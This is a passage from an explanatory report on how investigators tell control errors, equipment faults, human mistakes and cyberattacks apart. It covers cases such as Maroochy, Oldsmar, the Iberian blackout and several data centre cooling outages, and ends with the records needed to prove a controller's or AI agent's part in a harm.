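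The control equipment was new, so installation faults were a natural explanation. Engineers checked the equipment and reinstalled software, but the failures continued. Robert Yager, who worked for the supplier, Hunter Watertech, then began recording the radio traffic. According to the Queensland Court of Appeal's 2002 judgment, he found that disruptive messages carried the identification number of pumping station 14, but when he inspected the station, it was working properly.

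Yager then changed the real station's number from 14 to 3. Any messages generated by a fault in the station would now have carried the number 3. Messages still arrived marked 14, so they had to come from somewhere else. In April, police stopped a car containing a computer and radio equipment. Its driver, Vitek Boden, had worked for Hunter Watertech, and the council had refused him a job. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

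Replacing parts at Maroochy had produced only weak evidence, because a failure that an intruder starts and stops at will may seem to respond to a repair. Yager's test was much better because the two explanations predicted different results. The test depended on a record of individual messages, which he had to start collecting himself after the trouble began.

### The Illinois pump and the Oldsmar water plant

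Knowing about these attacks can lead people to make the opposite mistake and blame an attack for an equipment failure. In November 2011, a water pump failed at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. A technician found a connection from a Russian internet address in the control system's logs. A state intelligence centre reported that an intruder had switched the system on and off until the pump burned out. After the report leaked, news organisations described the failure as possibly the first destructive cyberattack on an American utility.

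The log accurately recorded a login from Russia, but the user was Jim Mimlitz, a contractor whose company had helped to set up the control system. He was on holiday there in June when the utility asked him to look at some data, and he logged in under his own name. He later told *Wired* that his username appeared beside the Russian address, and that nobody had phoned him before reporting an attack. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of an intrusion.

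The timing alone should have cast doubt on the story, because the login came five months before the pump failed. The only link between the two events was that someone found the login while looking for the cause of the failure. Pumps burn out regularly, so an ordinary failure was much more likely once the login had an innocent explanation. The log recorded where the connection came from, but the people reading it had not established who had made it or why.

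The case at Oldsmar, Florida, is less settled. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the city's water treatment plant reported that the cursor on his screen had moved by itself and changed the target level of sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Small amounts of sodium hydroxide make the water less acidic, but it is dangerous in large amounts. The operator immediately restored the setting, and nobody was harmed. Three days later, the county sheriff announced that someone had hacked the plant.

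In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, said that the incident had been an employee's error and that the FBI had reached the same conclusion. The FBI itself said only that it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident.

Failing to confirm an intrusion doesn't show that an employee made a mistake. Braithwaite was reporting someone else's investigation, and a city has reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody broke in. But the operator's report of a moving cursor is also limited evidence, because it doesn't identify who was moving it. The number could be a typing error, since adding two ones in front of 100 produces 11,100. But an intruder could have typed the same digits, so the number doesn't make an accident much more probable.

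An intruder and an employee would have left the same target value in the control system, so investigators need to know which keyboard or connection sent the command and who was using it. The public evidence doesn't justify the confidence with which the sheriff made the announcement or Braithwaite corrected it, but a long federal inquiry confirmed no intrusion, which makes an error more likely.

### The Iberian blackout

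At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. Investigators found no sign of an attack, though hackers were among the early suspects and a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. Others blamed a lack of inertia, the resistance to sudden changes that heavy spinning generators give a grid. The expert panel rejected this explanation too in its final report. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, published by the British energy research centre UKERC, the panel found that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the collapse.

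The 49-member panel worked under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. It concluded that a combination of factors caused the blackout, and that the key one was ineffective voltage control. ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), gives the following sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
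| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The power lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it pulls the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants used a simple fixed rule:

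reactive power absorbed = k × power generated

The ratio of reactive power absorbed to power generated, k, did not change with the voltage. If k is 0.2, a plant generating 100 megawatts absorbs 20 units of reactive power. When its output falls to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10, which raises the voltage even if the voltage is already too high. If the plant disconnects, it absorbs nothing. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage further and made other plants' protection more likely to disconnect them too.

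A controller following this rule would have passed any test for a fault, because its command was correct under its settings even though it harmed the grid. The panel found that protection settings, by contrast, diverged from the requirements at many plants. Power Magazine reported that in several cases generators' voltage-control settings seemed to be the manufacturer's defaults. An investigator would need to know whether anyone chose such a setting and, if so, who.

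Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage by adjusting their reactive power, but some did less than Spanish rules required. The rules did not specify how quickly stations had to respond, and stations faced no financial penalty for failing to comply. Transformers that adjust voltage automatically also reacted slowly. EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, explains that engineers set these transformers to respond after a delay and ignore small changes to avoid unnecessary switching.

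Human operators also made decisions that were sensible at the time but contributed to the conditions for the blackout a few minutes later. In Spain, shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, have to be switched by hand. The grid operator had disconnected some of them earlier, when voltage dipped during two episodes of oscillation. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The measures that calmed the oscillations had also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

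#### Missing recordings and unreliable clocks

The panel could not find the cause of every disconnection. When it asked the owners of generating plants for their fault recordings, they replied that they had none, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reported that Portugal and France supplied their data promptly, but that the panel found it harder to collect data from third parties in Spain.

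The gap in the data was even larger for small generators. Local network companies had no actual production data for those below one megawatt, which are mostly rooftop solar panels. According to pv magazine, two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, volunteered combined figures. These can show that many panels disconnected, but not why any particular one did.

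The panel warned that it had difficulty establishing the exact order of events, because the clocks on some recorders were not synchronized closely enough, and that its list might omit some disconnections. Suppose one recorder shows a solar plant disconnecting at 12:33:16.4 and another shows the local voltage jumping at 12:33:16.9. If either clock could be wrong by a second, investigators can't tell whether the disconnection raised the voltage or the high voltage caused the disconnection. The first failure would be in a different company's equipment in each case.

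The panel's main conclusion is still well supported. Measurements across the grid showed the rising voltage, and the fixed rule for wind and solar plants explains why they did not counteract it. The companies are now disputing which plant disconnected wrongly, and the gaps matter much more for that question.

#### Who says whose fault it was

The panel said it did not intend to assign liability. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, nevertheless headlined its response with the claim that it "did not fail". Red Eléctrica (2026) said the report showed no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout, and pointed to generators that disconnected incorrectly or provided too little voltage control. The power companies blame the operator. Marina Serrano, who leads their association, said the operator had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional spinning generation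 and had ignored earlier warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

Both sides can point to factors that the panel found, but neither can cite its report as a finding of fault, because the panel chose not to judge responsibility. The report therefore doesn't clear Red Eléctrica, and the generators' failures don't show that Red Eléctrica planned the day well. Several of these factors may each have been a but-for cause.

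Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, must decide whether companies broke the rules, and it announced its first proceedings in April 2026 (CNMC, 2026). Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings* reports the regulator's statement that the proceedings do not by themselves show that the companies under investigation caused the blackout. The regulator also rejects the power companies' complaint that the voltage control rules were inadequate. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's finding that those rules did not require a particular speed of response, though a company could still have broken the rules that did exist.

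El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by 3 December 2026 the regulator had calculated the first fines, which were for minor infringements. The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). A fine for a minor infringement would establish that a rule was broken, but it might reveal little about what caused the blackout.

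### What industrial controllers record

The missing recordings in Spain are typical of industrial equipment. *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)* (Salfati and Pease, 2022) is guidance written for NIST, the US standards agency, on investigating computers that run physical processes, which the industry calls "operational technology". It explains that many older systems produce little or no data that would help an investigator, and that controllers often run undocumented software that outsiders struggle to analyse.

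What survives an incident depends on the plant, but the usual pattern is roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Where it is kept | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and target values | Process-data archive | Too infrequent for fast events; repeats any false reading |
| Buttons pressed and alarms dismissed | Operator's control screen | May show the workstation but not the person |
| Valves moved by hand and repairs | Operators' logbook | Depends on someone writing it down |
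| The controller's program | Engineering workstation, with a running copy in the controller | The two copies may differ |
| The controller's working memory | Controller | Usually lost when the power goes off |
| Messages between devices | Network recorder, if the plant has one | Nobody can recover messages that went unrecorded |

The archive is often the most useful of these, but it was designed for running the plant. If a controller runs its program every 50 milliseconds and the archive stores one value a second, the archive misses 19 of every 20 cycles. Many archives also save space by discarding readings that have barely changed. These gaps do little harm when a tank fills over several hours, but they can hide an entire fault that lasts half a second.

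The logbook can matter as much as any digital record. In an example from Salfati and Pease, pressure rises in a system either because an operator closed a valve by hand or because malicious code changed a value in the controller. The archive might show the same pressure curve in both cases. A logbook entry saying that someone had closed the valve at 14:10 would distinguish the two, provided that the wall clock and the archive's clock agreed.

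Investigators can check a controller's program more reliably by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of an approved copy stored elsewhere. Changing even one character of the program changes the fingerprint. The plant must have saved the approved copy before the incident, and the comparison covers only what the controller reports or investigators can extract from it, so it can miss code that exists only in working memory. Researchers have read that memory through test connections on a controller's circuit board, but this requires specialist equipment and knowledge of the particular model, and it works only if the controller has not lost power.

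A matching fingerprint shows that nobody changed the program, but not that the program made a good decision. The wind and solar plants in Spain could have passed this check while following their unhelpful rule, and so could a learned controller whose approved model had learned something wrong.

The same blind spot affects how plants classify incidents. Salfati and Pease note that staff must distinguish malfunctions from attacks, though the two usually begin with similar symptoms. Treating every malfunction as a possible attack will exhaust staff with false alarms, while treating every one as routine will cause them to miss the start of a real attack. As a compromise, Salfati and Pease propose that the control room and the security staff each make a quick check and compare results. If technical inspection finds no cause, managers decide whether to treat the event as a possible attack.

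That procedure would have suited Petro Rabigh in June 2017, when a test that found no fault should have led to more questions. It fits less well when a controller issues a bad command without being broken or under attack. Control engineers may catch the error when they examine the software, but the procedure has no separate outcome for it. Staff could rule out an attack, fail to find a broken part, and still write "intermittent fault" in the repair history.

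NIST's draft guide for manufacturers, *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), works through attack scenarios and how to restore operations after them. Restoring a plant quickly can conflict with investigating the incident, and existing standards do little to resolve this. *Everyone Needs AIR* (Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras, 2025) found that industrial standards call for reporting incidents and preserving evidence but don't specify what data to capture.

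## What evidence do building automation failures leave?

A building automation system is the network of controllers that runs a building's heating, cooling and ventilation. It often also controls the lighting, the door locks, and the fans and dampers that keep smoke out of stairwells during a fire. Dampers are plates that open or close an air duct. Most of the controllers follow fixed rules.

In a typical large building, chillers cool water and pumps send the water to air handling units, which heat or cool air and blow it through ducts. Terminal units near the rooms adjust the airflow, and many can reheat the air with a small coil. A central computer sets schedules and target temperatures, and collects alarms.

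A building automation failure in an office usually wastes energy and makes people uncomfortable, so few people investigate it closely. But a data centre that overheats can stop a bank or an exchange from operating, and its owners sometimes explain what happened.

### What the system records

Each value in a building automation system is called a point. A chiller plant specification from the University of Missouri System lists the command to start a pump and the pump's run status as separate points. The run status comes from a relay that senses electric current. If the system stores both points, an investigator can distinguish a pump that never received a start command from one that received it and failed. Current in the motor doesn't prove that water moved, because a closed valve may have blocked the pipe.

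Control status is harder to recover. In BACnet, a common communication standard for building controls, a point that accepts commands has 16 priority slots, and the highest-priority slot in use sets its value. The top slots are for life safety, so a fire alarm can override an ordinary schedule, and a technician's manual override normally goes in slot 8. But a log of the point's value alone doesn't show which slot the value came from, so it can't show whether the fire system, a technician or the schedule stopped a fan at 2 a.m.

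The system also keeps a history only for the points that someone chose to log. A BACnet trend log holds a fixed number of entries and, when full, either overwrites the oldest or stops recording. A 1,000-entry log covers a little over ten days at one reading every 15 minutes, but less than 17 hours at one reading a minute. A central server can copy the entries before they are overwritten, but only if someone has set it up to. Technicians may also switch logs off to reduce network traffic, and because the building runs just as well without them, this may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

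Many building owners run fault-detection software that searches the building's data for signs of trouble, but it can produce so many records that a new and serious fault is easy to miss. Crowe (2023) describes a hospital where such software produced 443,308 daily fault records in a year, or about 1,215 a day, from only 34 different faults. Each record covers one fault on one piece of equipment on one day, so a fault that nobody repairs produces another record every day.

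### What goes wrong, and how often

The largest body of field data comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses fault reports from six software companies and one large property owner. The data cover at least a year for 90% of the buildings.

| | Air handling units | Terminal units |
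|---|---|---|
| Units studied | 3,660 | 53,865 |
| Units with a reported fault on an average day | 40% | 30% |
| Average number of faults per unit per month | 3 | 1 |
| Most common fault, and share of units that ever had it | Supply air does not match its target temperature (55%) | Faulty room temperature sensor, or abnormal room temperature (46% each) |

These figures don't show what share of faults came from control logic, sensors, equipment or people. Some of the reported faults are problems with a specific component, such as a frozen sensor, but others are only symptoms. "Supply air temperature abnormal" could mean that the air is too warm or that the thermometer is wrong. Of the 21 most common faults in air handling units, 12 were symptoms, including the top four. The most common one can have a cause outside the unit, such as a problem in the chilled water supply.

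Sensors accounted for five of those 21 fault types, and valves and dampers for three each. These are counts of fault types, not of how often each fault occurred, so they can't be converted into percentages of all failures.

Data on human error are even scarcer. Crowe and colleagues cite a study by Torabi and others that used published work and 11 interviews to classify people's mistakes in air handling controls, but did not measure how often each part of the system failed. An earlier review by Kim, Trenbath and colleagues, *Research challenges and directions in HVAC fault prevalence*, covered 26 papers and 25 expert interviews and found little research with the necessary detail. For data centres, the Uptime Institute, which assesses how operators run them, reports that human error contributes to most outages, though a faulty part or a bad command may also have contributed to the same outages.

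The software that produced the Berkeley Lab data can also raise false alarms, although early results from site visits suggested that its reports were generally accurate. The buildings were not a representative sample, and owners who buy such software may look after their buildings better than most.

The most common check compares the measured air temperature with the target, so it is much better at finding equipment that fails to carry out a decision than at finding a bad decision. If a controller chooses a bad target and the equipment reaches it, the two temperatures match and the software reports nothing.

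### How normal comfort can hide an error

Suppose an air handling unit should supply air at 18°C, and the air entering it is already at 18°C. Neither the heating coil nor the cooling coil is needed. Because of a logic error, the controller opens the heating valve and warms the air to 24°C. The cooling coil, which comes next, brings it back to 18°C, so the rooms stay comfortable and nobody complains.

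The waste depends on how much air passes through:

heat added = air flow × specific heat of air × temperature rise

Air has a specific heat of about 1 kilojoule per kilogram per degree, so the heating coil adds about 30 kilowatts when it warms 5 kilograms of air a second by 6 degrees. The cooling coil removes the same amount. Over a day, this adds up to about 720 kilowatt-hours each of unnecessary heating and cooling.

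A worn heating valve that leaks hot water would produce the same temperatures and energy bill as a controller that opens the valve during cooling. The command to the valve is 0% if the valve leaks and above zero if the controller opened it. Heating and cooling at the same time can also be deliberate, because many systems cool all the air enough for the warmest room and reheat it for the others.

The error may not cause discomfort until months later, and it may then look like an equipment problem. If the cooling coil can remove 100 kilowatts and uses 30 of them to offset the heating, 70 are left for the building. On a hot afternoon when the building needs 85, the rooms become too warm. A technician finds the cooling valve fully open and concludes that the coil is too small. A bigger coil would cool the rooms enough, so the repair history would record an undersized coil instead of a control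 error.

Software can find some of these conflicts without extra sensors. NIST tested rules based on the balance of air and energy in an air handling unit. The rules require only the sensor data and control signals that such systems commonly hold. In a later trial at a college arts centre in Maryland, NIST (2019) used a related tool to check the building's operating data against expert rules.

A rule can flag heating that works against cooling, but to call it a control error, an investigator also needs to know what the controller should have done. Published control sequences help, and the engineering society ASHRAE provides them for air handling units in its Guideline 36. However, Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues say in *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)* that owners of existing buildings have been slow to adopt it. In buildings that don't follow a published sequence, the intended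 logic may exist only in the program whose behaviour is in question.

### Three data centre outages

The explanation changed after each of these outages, and in no consistent direction.

| Outage | First explanation | Later explanation | Evidence behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Sydney, August 2023 | A power surge, then too few staff | Chillers did not restart automatically, and staff restarted them in a poor order | Pumps had received no run signal; times and order of the restarts |
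| Equinix, Singapore, October 2023 | A "technical issue" with cooling | A contractor sent a wrong signal that closed valves | Probably a command log or the contractor's account |
| CyrusOne, Aurora, Illinois, November 2025 | A chiller plant failure | Staff and contractors did not drain cooling towers correctly | Probably a comparison of the written procedure with what staff did |

#### Microsoft in Sydney

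On 30 August 2023, Microsoft's Australia East region lost cooling in two data halls. A notice to customers, which PwC (2023) reproduced on a status page, said that a "power surge" had tripped the cooling units. Microsoft later described a brief drop in voltage instead and traced it to a lightning strike 18 miles away.

In its preliminary review, Microsoft said that the night team had been too small to restart the chillers in time and that it had increased the team from three people to seven. iTnews and Data Center Dynamics put the staffing shortage in their headlines, *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out* and *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*. But the review also included a more informative detail, that the chillers had not restarted automatically because their pumps "did not get the run signal from the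 chillers."

The missing signal suggested that the problem lay in whatever should have commanded the pump, though a technician looking at the stopped pump might suspect its motor. Microsoft said it was working with the manufacturer to find out why the chillers had not sent the command.

According to Microsoft's later account, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, 13 chillers needed a manual restart, and technicians went from rooftop to rooftop to reach them. By the time they got to the last five, the water in the cooling loop was too hot, and a protective function blocked the restart. The function was working as designed, but the chillers could easily have looked broken. Staff shut down the remaining servers at 11:34 UTC, which let the water cool, and the chillers were running again 38 minutes later.

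Microsoft later said the same team could have prevented the outage by starting with the buildings that produced the most heat. It also corrected its count of three people, which had included only those available to reset chillers. Michael Hughes, who ran its data centre operations in the region, said software should have restarted the chillers automatically. Microsoft then updated the chiller management system.

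That makes the automatic restart a strong candidate for a but-for cause. The update is weaker evidence than the missing signal, since companies often fix weaknesses that did not cause the incident. Staffing may also have mattered, because a larger team might have reached the last five chillers in time. John Booth, a data centre consultant, saw a more basic flaw in the design and argued that backup generators should have kept the cooling running through the voltage drop.

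Protective functions played a larger part in another Microsoft outage, on 29 May 2026, when a thunderstorm cut power to the West US 2 region. The generators started correctly, but parts of the cooling system faulted and locked themselves out. According to the preliminary review in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), this happened in several zones that Microsoft designs to fail independently. Unrelated faults would seldom occur in several zones at once, so these suggest a shared cause, such as the storm's electrical disturbance or the protection logic. Microsoft said the logic seemed to prioritise protecting equipment over keeping the service running. A controller may therefore have followed its settings and still helped to cause the harm, as with Spain's wind and solar plants.

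#### Equinix in Singapore

The outage on 14 October 2023 took down services at two banks, DBS and Citibank. Equinix, which ran the data centre, first reported a "technical issue" and then a problem with the chilled water system (Data Center Dynamics, *Equinix data center outage causes banking issues across Singapore*). Two days after the outage, Equinix added that the problem had followed a planned system upgrade (Business Today, *DBS, Citibank outage due to cooling system technical issue at data centre*, 2023).

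Equinix later gave a much more specific explanation. It said that during the upgrade a contractor had "incorrectly sent a signal" that shut the valves on the buffer tanks, which hold a reserve of cold water (Data Center Dynamics, *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor*). If Equinix is right, the valves worked as commanded, and replacing them would not have helped.

The explanation of "contractor error" comes from the company that hired the contractor, and it covers several kinds of mistake. The contractor may have clicked the wrong button, or loaded a program that sent the command later. The automation system might also have been able to reject a command that cut off the cooling while the servers were running.

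The cooling failure was also not the only cause of the disruption. TechSpot reported 2.5 million failed payments and cash machine transactions. Singapore's government said that a network misconfiguration had prevented DBS from switching to its backup data centre. Even a complete log of the building's valves would not have recorded that misconfiguration.

#### CyrusOne in Aurora

In late November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre stopped trading on markets run by CME Group for more than ten hours. Early coverage described a chiller plant failure. Dey (2025), in *Data center operator CyrusOne adds more cooling after outage, Bloomberg News reports*, wrote on 30 November that the company had installed extra backup cooling, which suggests an equipment problem.

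About a week after the outage, CyrusOne gave a different account, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The company said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and that the cooling system became overloaded. Cooling towers release a building's heat outdoors by evaporating water, which can freeze in winter.

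Both accounts may be accurate, because a mistake with the towers could have led to the failure in the chiller plant. However, lists of outages usually give each outage only one label, and Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* labeled this one a "Mechanical and Thermal Single-Point Failure". Anyone who used such a list to estimate how often people cause outages would count this one as an equipment failure. The same bias affected the repair history in the invented cooling-valve example.

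CyrusOne's explanation is plausible, since a company gains little by admitting that its staff ignored a procedure. But blaming staff can also draw attention away from a design that let one lapse stop a major exchange. The statement does not cover what the cooling controllers did as the temperature rose, or whether an early alarm gave staff time to act.

### When the log itself is wrong: Lviv

In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost their heating for two days, according to CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack*. Intruders had interfered with the heating system's controllers. SecurityWeek reported that Dragos, a security company that analysed the attack, said the controllers' readings showed hot water when the water was cold. No AI controller is known to have been involved.

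A more detailed log would have helped in the outages above, but not in Lviv, where more readings from the same controllers would only have added false evidence that the heating was working. Residents' cold radiators were better evidence of whether the heating worked than the log was.

A second thermometer or a different kind of meter can expose a false reading, provided it does not report through the same controller. Suppose a log shows 10 kilograms of water a second leaving a heating plant at 80°C and returning at 50°C. Water carries about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so the plant would be delivering about 1,260 kilowatts of heat. If a separate fuel meter shows the boilers burned almost no fuel, at least one of the readings is false.

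That comparison would show that the temperature was false but not why, because a broken sensor can also report hot water. If many controllers began to give false readings at the same time, separate sensor failures would be a very unlikely cause. An intruder or a faulty software update could explain the readings.

### Learned controllers in buildings

In buildings, a learned controller usually chooses targets, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and conventional fixed-rule controllers move the valves and run the pumps to reach them. Google's data centre system worked roughly this way in 2018. In 2022 DeepMind and Google, working with the equipment maker Trane, reported that a learned controller cut cooling energy use by about 9% and 13% in live tests at two commercial sites.

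Under this arrangement, a trend log would store a new target temperature of 10°C, but it might not show whether a model, a schedule or a technician had set it. The model's inputs, version and rejected options would be in the supplier's own records, if it kept any.

Suppose a model raises the chilled water target from 7°C to 10°C to save energy. The chillers reach the new target exactly, so the fault-detection software detects no deviation. On a humid afternoon, the warmer water can't remove enough heat, and a technician finds a hot room with its cooling valve fully open. As with the coil that seemed too small, the evidence in the room suggests an equipment problem.

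The companies' explanations for the Sydney, West US 2, Singapore and Aurora outages do not mention a learned controller. For the two Microsoft outages, this is fairly good evidence that no model's decision was to blame, because a missing run signal and a protective lockout are enough to explain why the cooling did not recover. The short statements from Equinix and CyrusOne give much less detail about how the controls worked.

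The four outages are too few to show much about how safe learned controllers are, even if none involved one. Suppose learned controllers ran the cooling in 10% of data centres and failed as often as conventional ones. Four outages chosen at random would then include none of their failures 66% of the time. If learned controllers failed twice as often, the probability would still be 45%. The Berkeley Lab data can't be used to compare the two kinds of controller, because its fault names identify the equipment, location, component and type of fault, but not the kind of controller.

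## What must be recorded for a controller's part in a harm to be provable?

In the Sydney outage, a single missing run signal moved suspicion from the pumps to whatever should have commanded them. To prove that a controller's decision contributed to a harm, an investigator must show that the controller was in command, that it sent the harmful command, that the equipment carried it out, and that a different command would have avoided the harm. Records made at the time can establish the first three points, but the fourth also requires replay or simulation.

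### What each record excludes

| Record | Rival explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Control status, with the time and reason for each change | The operator was in command |
| Sensor data as the controller received it | The controller never had the information it needed |
| Command sent | The controller chose correctly and the equipment failed |
| Independent feedback from the actuator | The equipment did something other than what the controller commanded |
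| Operator inputs | The operator pressed, turned or switched something |
| Alerts, both issued and delivered | The operator ignored a warning |
| Faults, with a regular sign that the recorder is working | A part or the recorder had already failed |
| Model version and settings | A different program, or a setting that someone chose, produced the behaviour |
| Shared clock | The supposed cause came after its effect |

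Steering, acceleration and braking each need their own control status, rather than a single on/off flag for the whole system. In Key Largo, the driver's foot set the speed while the system kept steering. The car also did not record why Autopilot gave up control, which left it unclear whether the driver, a fault or the software had turned it off.

The recorder should copy sensor data at the point where it enters the model. Other software may crop, shrink or compress a camera image before then. If the recorder keeps only the original image, an investigator may see an obstacle that was missing from the model's input. Even an exact copy of the input may contain a false reading, as in Lviv, so investigators also need data from a separate sensor.

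Actuator feedback also has to be measured independently of the command. If a controller copies its own command into the feedback field, the two will always match, even when a valve has jammed. A sensor on the valve stem or the steering gear can show that the actuator didn't follow the command.

A record must distinguish a reading of zero from a missing reading. A brake signal that stays at zero shows that nobody pressed the pedal, provided the sensor was working, but a missing signal does not show whether anyone did. The recorders' clocks must also differ by less than the time between events. Some recorders' clocks in the Iberian blackout did not meet this requirement.

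For a language-model agent, investigators need four further records: its instructions, its context, its tool calls and the randomness in its choices. Suppose an agent that manages a building closes a cooling valve and a server room overheats. The instructions show whether a person told it to close the valve. The context is everything else the model worked from, such as documents, images and earlier messages. It might include a maintenance note that wrongly listed the room as empty. The tool calls show whether the agent asked for the valve to be 50% open and the valve's driver software changed this to 5%. The randomness matters because a language model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a probability, and software then draws one. Without a record of the draws, an investigator can't tell exactly how chance affected the decision.

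### The ethical black box

Roboticists have tested records of this kind in staged accidents. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then drafted an open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot. Separate fields hold an actuator's commanded and actual values, the robot's decision and the reason for it, and the times on the robot's clock and the recorder's own. New records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full.

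The draft makes almost all the operational fields optional. Its example record for a wheeled robot contains the actual wheel angles but not the commanded ones, so an investigator couldn't tell how well the wheels had followed their commands. By default, the draft suggests recording data from actuators and short-range sensors once every two seconds. The fixed rule that drives the Unitree G1's joints would run 400 times in that interval.

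The draft's example of a full log also shows, by accident, how a time stamp can mislead. A "Run" command is stamped almost 11 seconds earlier than the record before it, at exactly the same time as an earlier "Halt" command. This is probably a copying error, but in a real log an investigator would have to find out whether the robot had received contradictory orders at the same moment.

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, staged three investigations with such recorders.

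| Date | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | A care robot seems not to have called for help after an elderly person collapsed | Investigators correctly deduced the robot's role |
| June 2023 | A girl becomes distressed by her robot dog, whose behaviour a software virus has changed | Investigators found the cause of the robot's misbehaviour |
| February 2024 | A warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton is hurt by a falling box | Investigators found a loss of power |

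For the care robot, volunteers acted out the accident around a Pepper humanoid. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes an April 2022 pilot in which only the volunteer playing the victim knew the whole scenario. The investigators knew nothing in advance and worked from the scene, the robot's data and witnesses who were not always reliable. For the robot dog, RoboTIPS staged only the investigation, because simulating psychological harm to a child would have been unethical.

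The exoskeleton trial tested whether investigators could use a log to correct a plausible story of operator error. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), a worker called Paul scuffled with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul ignored advice to take a break and went on lifting boxes unsupervised until one fell on his face. He said the suit had stopped responding. The manager thought Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement.

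The recorder stored 12 values once a second, and all of them dropped to zero at the time of the accident. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. The organisers had planned the power cut, so this conclusion was correct. Paul had broken the safety rules, but that did not explain why the suit froze.

A failed recorder could also have produced the zeros, which made them less conclusive. Paul's testimony made a power cut the better explanation. After the trial, the team recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered and working.

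The investigators were much less confident about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement by the suit, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from saving muscle sensor data. The suit also powered only the elbows, so Paul could have pushed Mike from the shoulder while keeping his elbows still.

These trials show that investigators can use such logs successfully, but not how much the logs helped, because no second team investigated the same accidents without them. Pepper also followed a predefined behaviour, so its case was easier to investigate than one involving a learned model. The exoskeleton investigators had trouble interpreting the data and wanted a way to plot it or play it back. They thought they should have read the log before interviewing the witnesses, but warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record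 only part of what happened.

### How far back should the record begin?

SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends recording the five seconds before an event, the same as an ordinary event data recorder. Its stated reason is that no facts show a longer recording would change the outcome of any crash analysis.

The San Antonio crash is evidence against that, because the NTSB needed the alerts from 8 and 29 seconds before impact to show that the driver had been distracted for longer than five seconds. A car's detailed recording should begin before the danger comes into view, and early enough to include the last handover of control. The Honda in San Antonio was in view for about 12 seconds. A 30-second recording would have covered that period and both alerts.

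Thirty seconds is far too short for many plants and buildings. Suppose a data centre's cooling loop holds 20,000 kilograms of water, its chillers stop, and the servers add 1,000 kilowatts of heat. Water takes about 4.2 kilojoules to warm one kilogram by one degree, so the time for the loop to warm by 10 degrees is:

20,000 × 4.2 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes

If the high temperature triggered a recording that reached back 30 seconds, the recording would begin more than 13 minutes after the chillers stopped. It would also miss a change that a technician had made to a setting the week before.

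The system should keep two kinds of record. Control status, settings and software versions change rarely, so the system can log every change and keep the log for years. High-frequency sensor data needs much more space, so the system can save it in detail only around an event. For automated vehicles, GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* (DSSAD stands for "data storage system for automated driving") calls for time-stamped events, such as switching a feature on or off, plus continuous data around a collision or similar trigger.

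### What storage costs

Ordinary signals take up little space. For 200 signals of 4 bytes each, saved ten times a second, the arithmetic is:

200 × 4 × 10 = 8,000 bytes, or 8 kB, a second

Cameras and language models need far more storage. The table assumes a compressed video stream of 4 megabits a second, uncompressed images of 1,280 by 960 pixels at 30 a second, and a language model that makes a decision every ten seconds with 400 kB of text in its context.

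| Data | 30 seconds | One day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 signals | 240 kB | 690 MB |
| Language model's full context | 1.2 MB | 3.5 GB |
| One camera, compressed | 15 MB | 43 GB |
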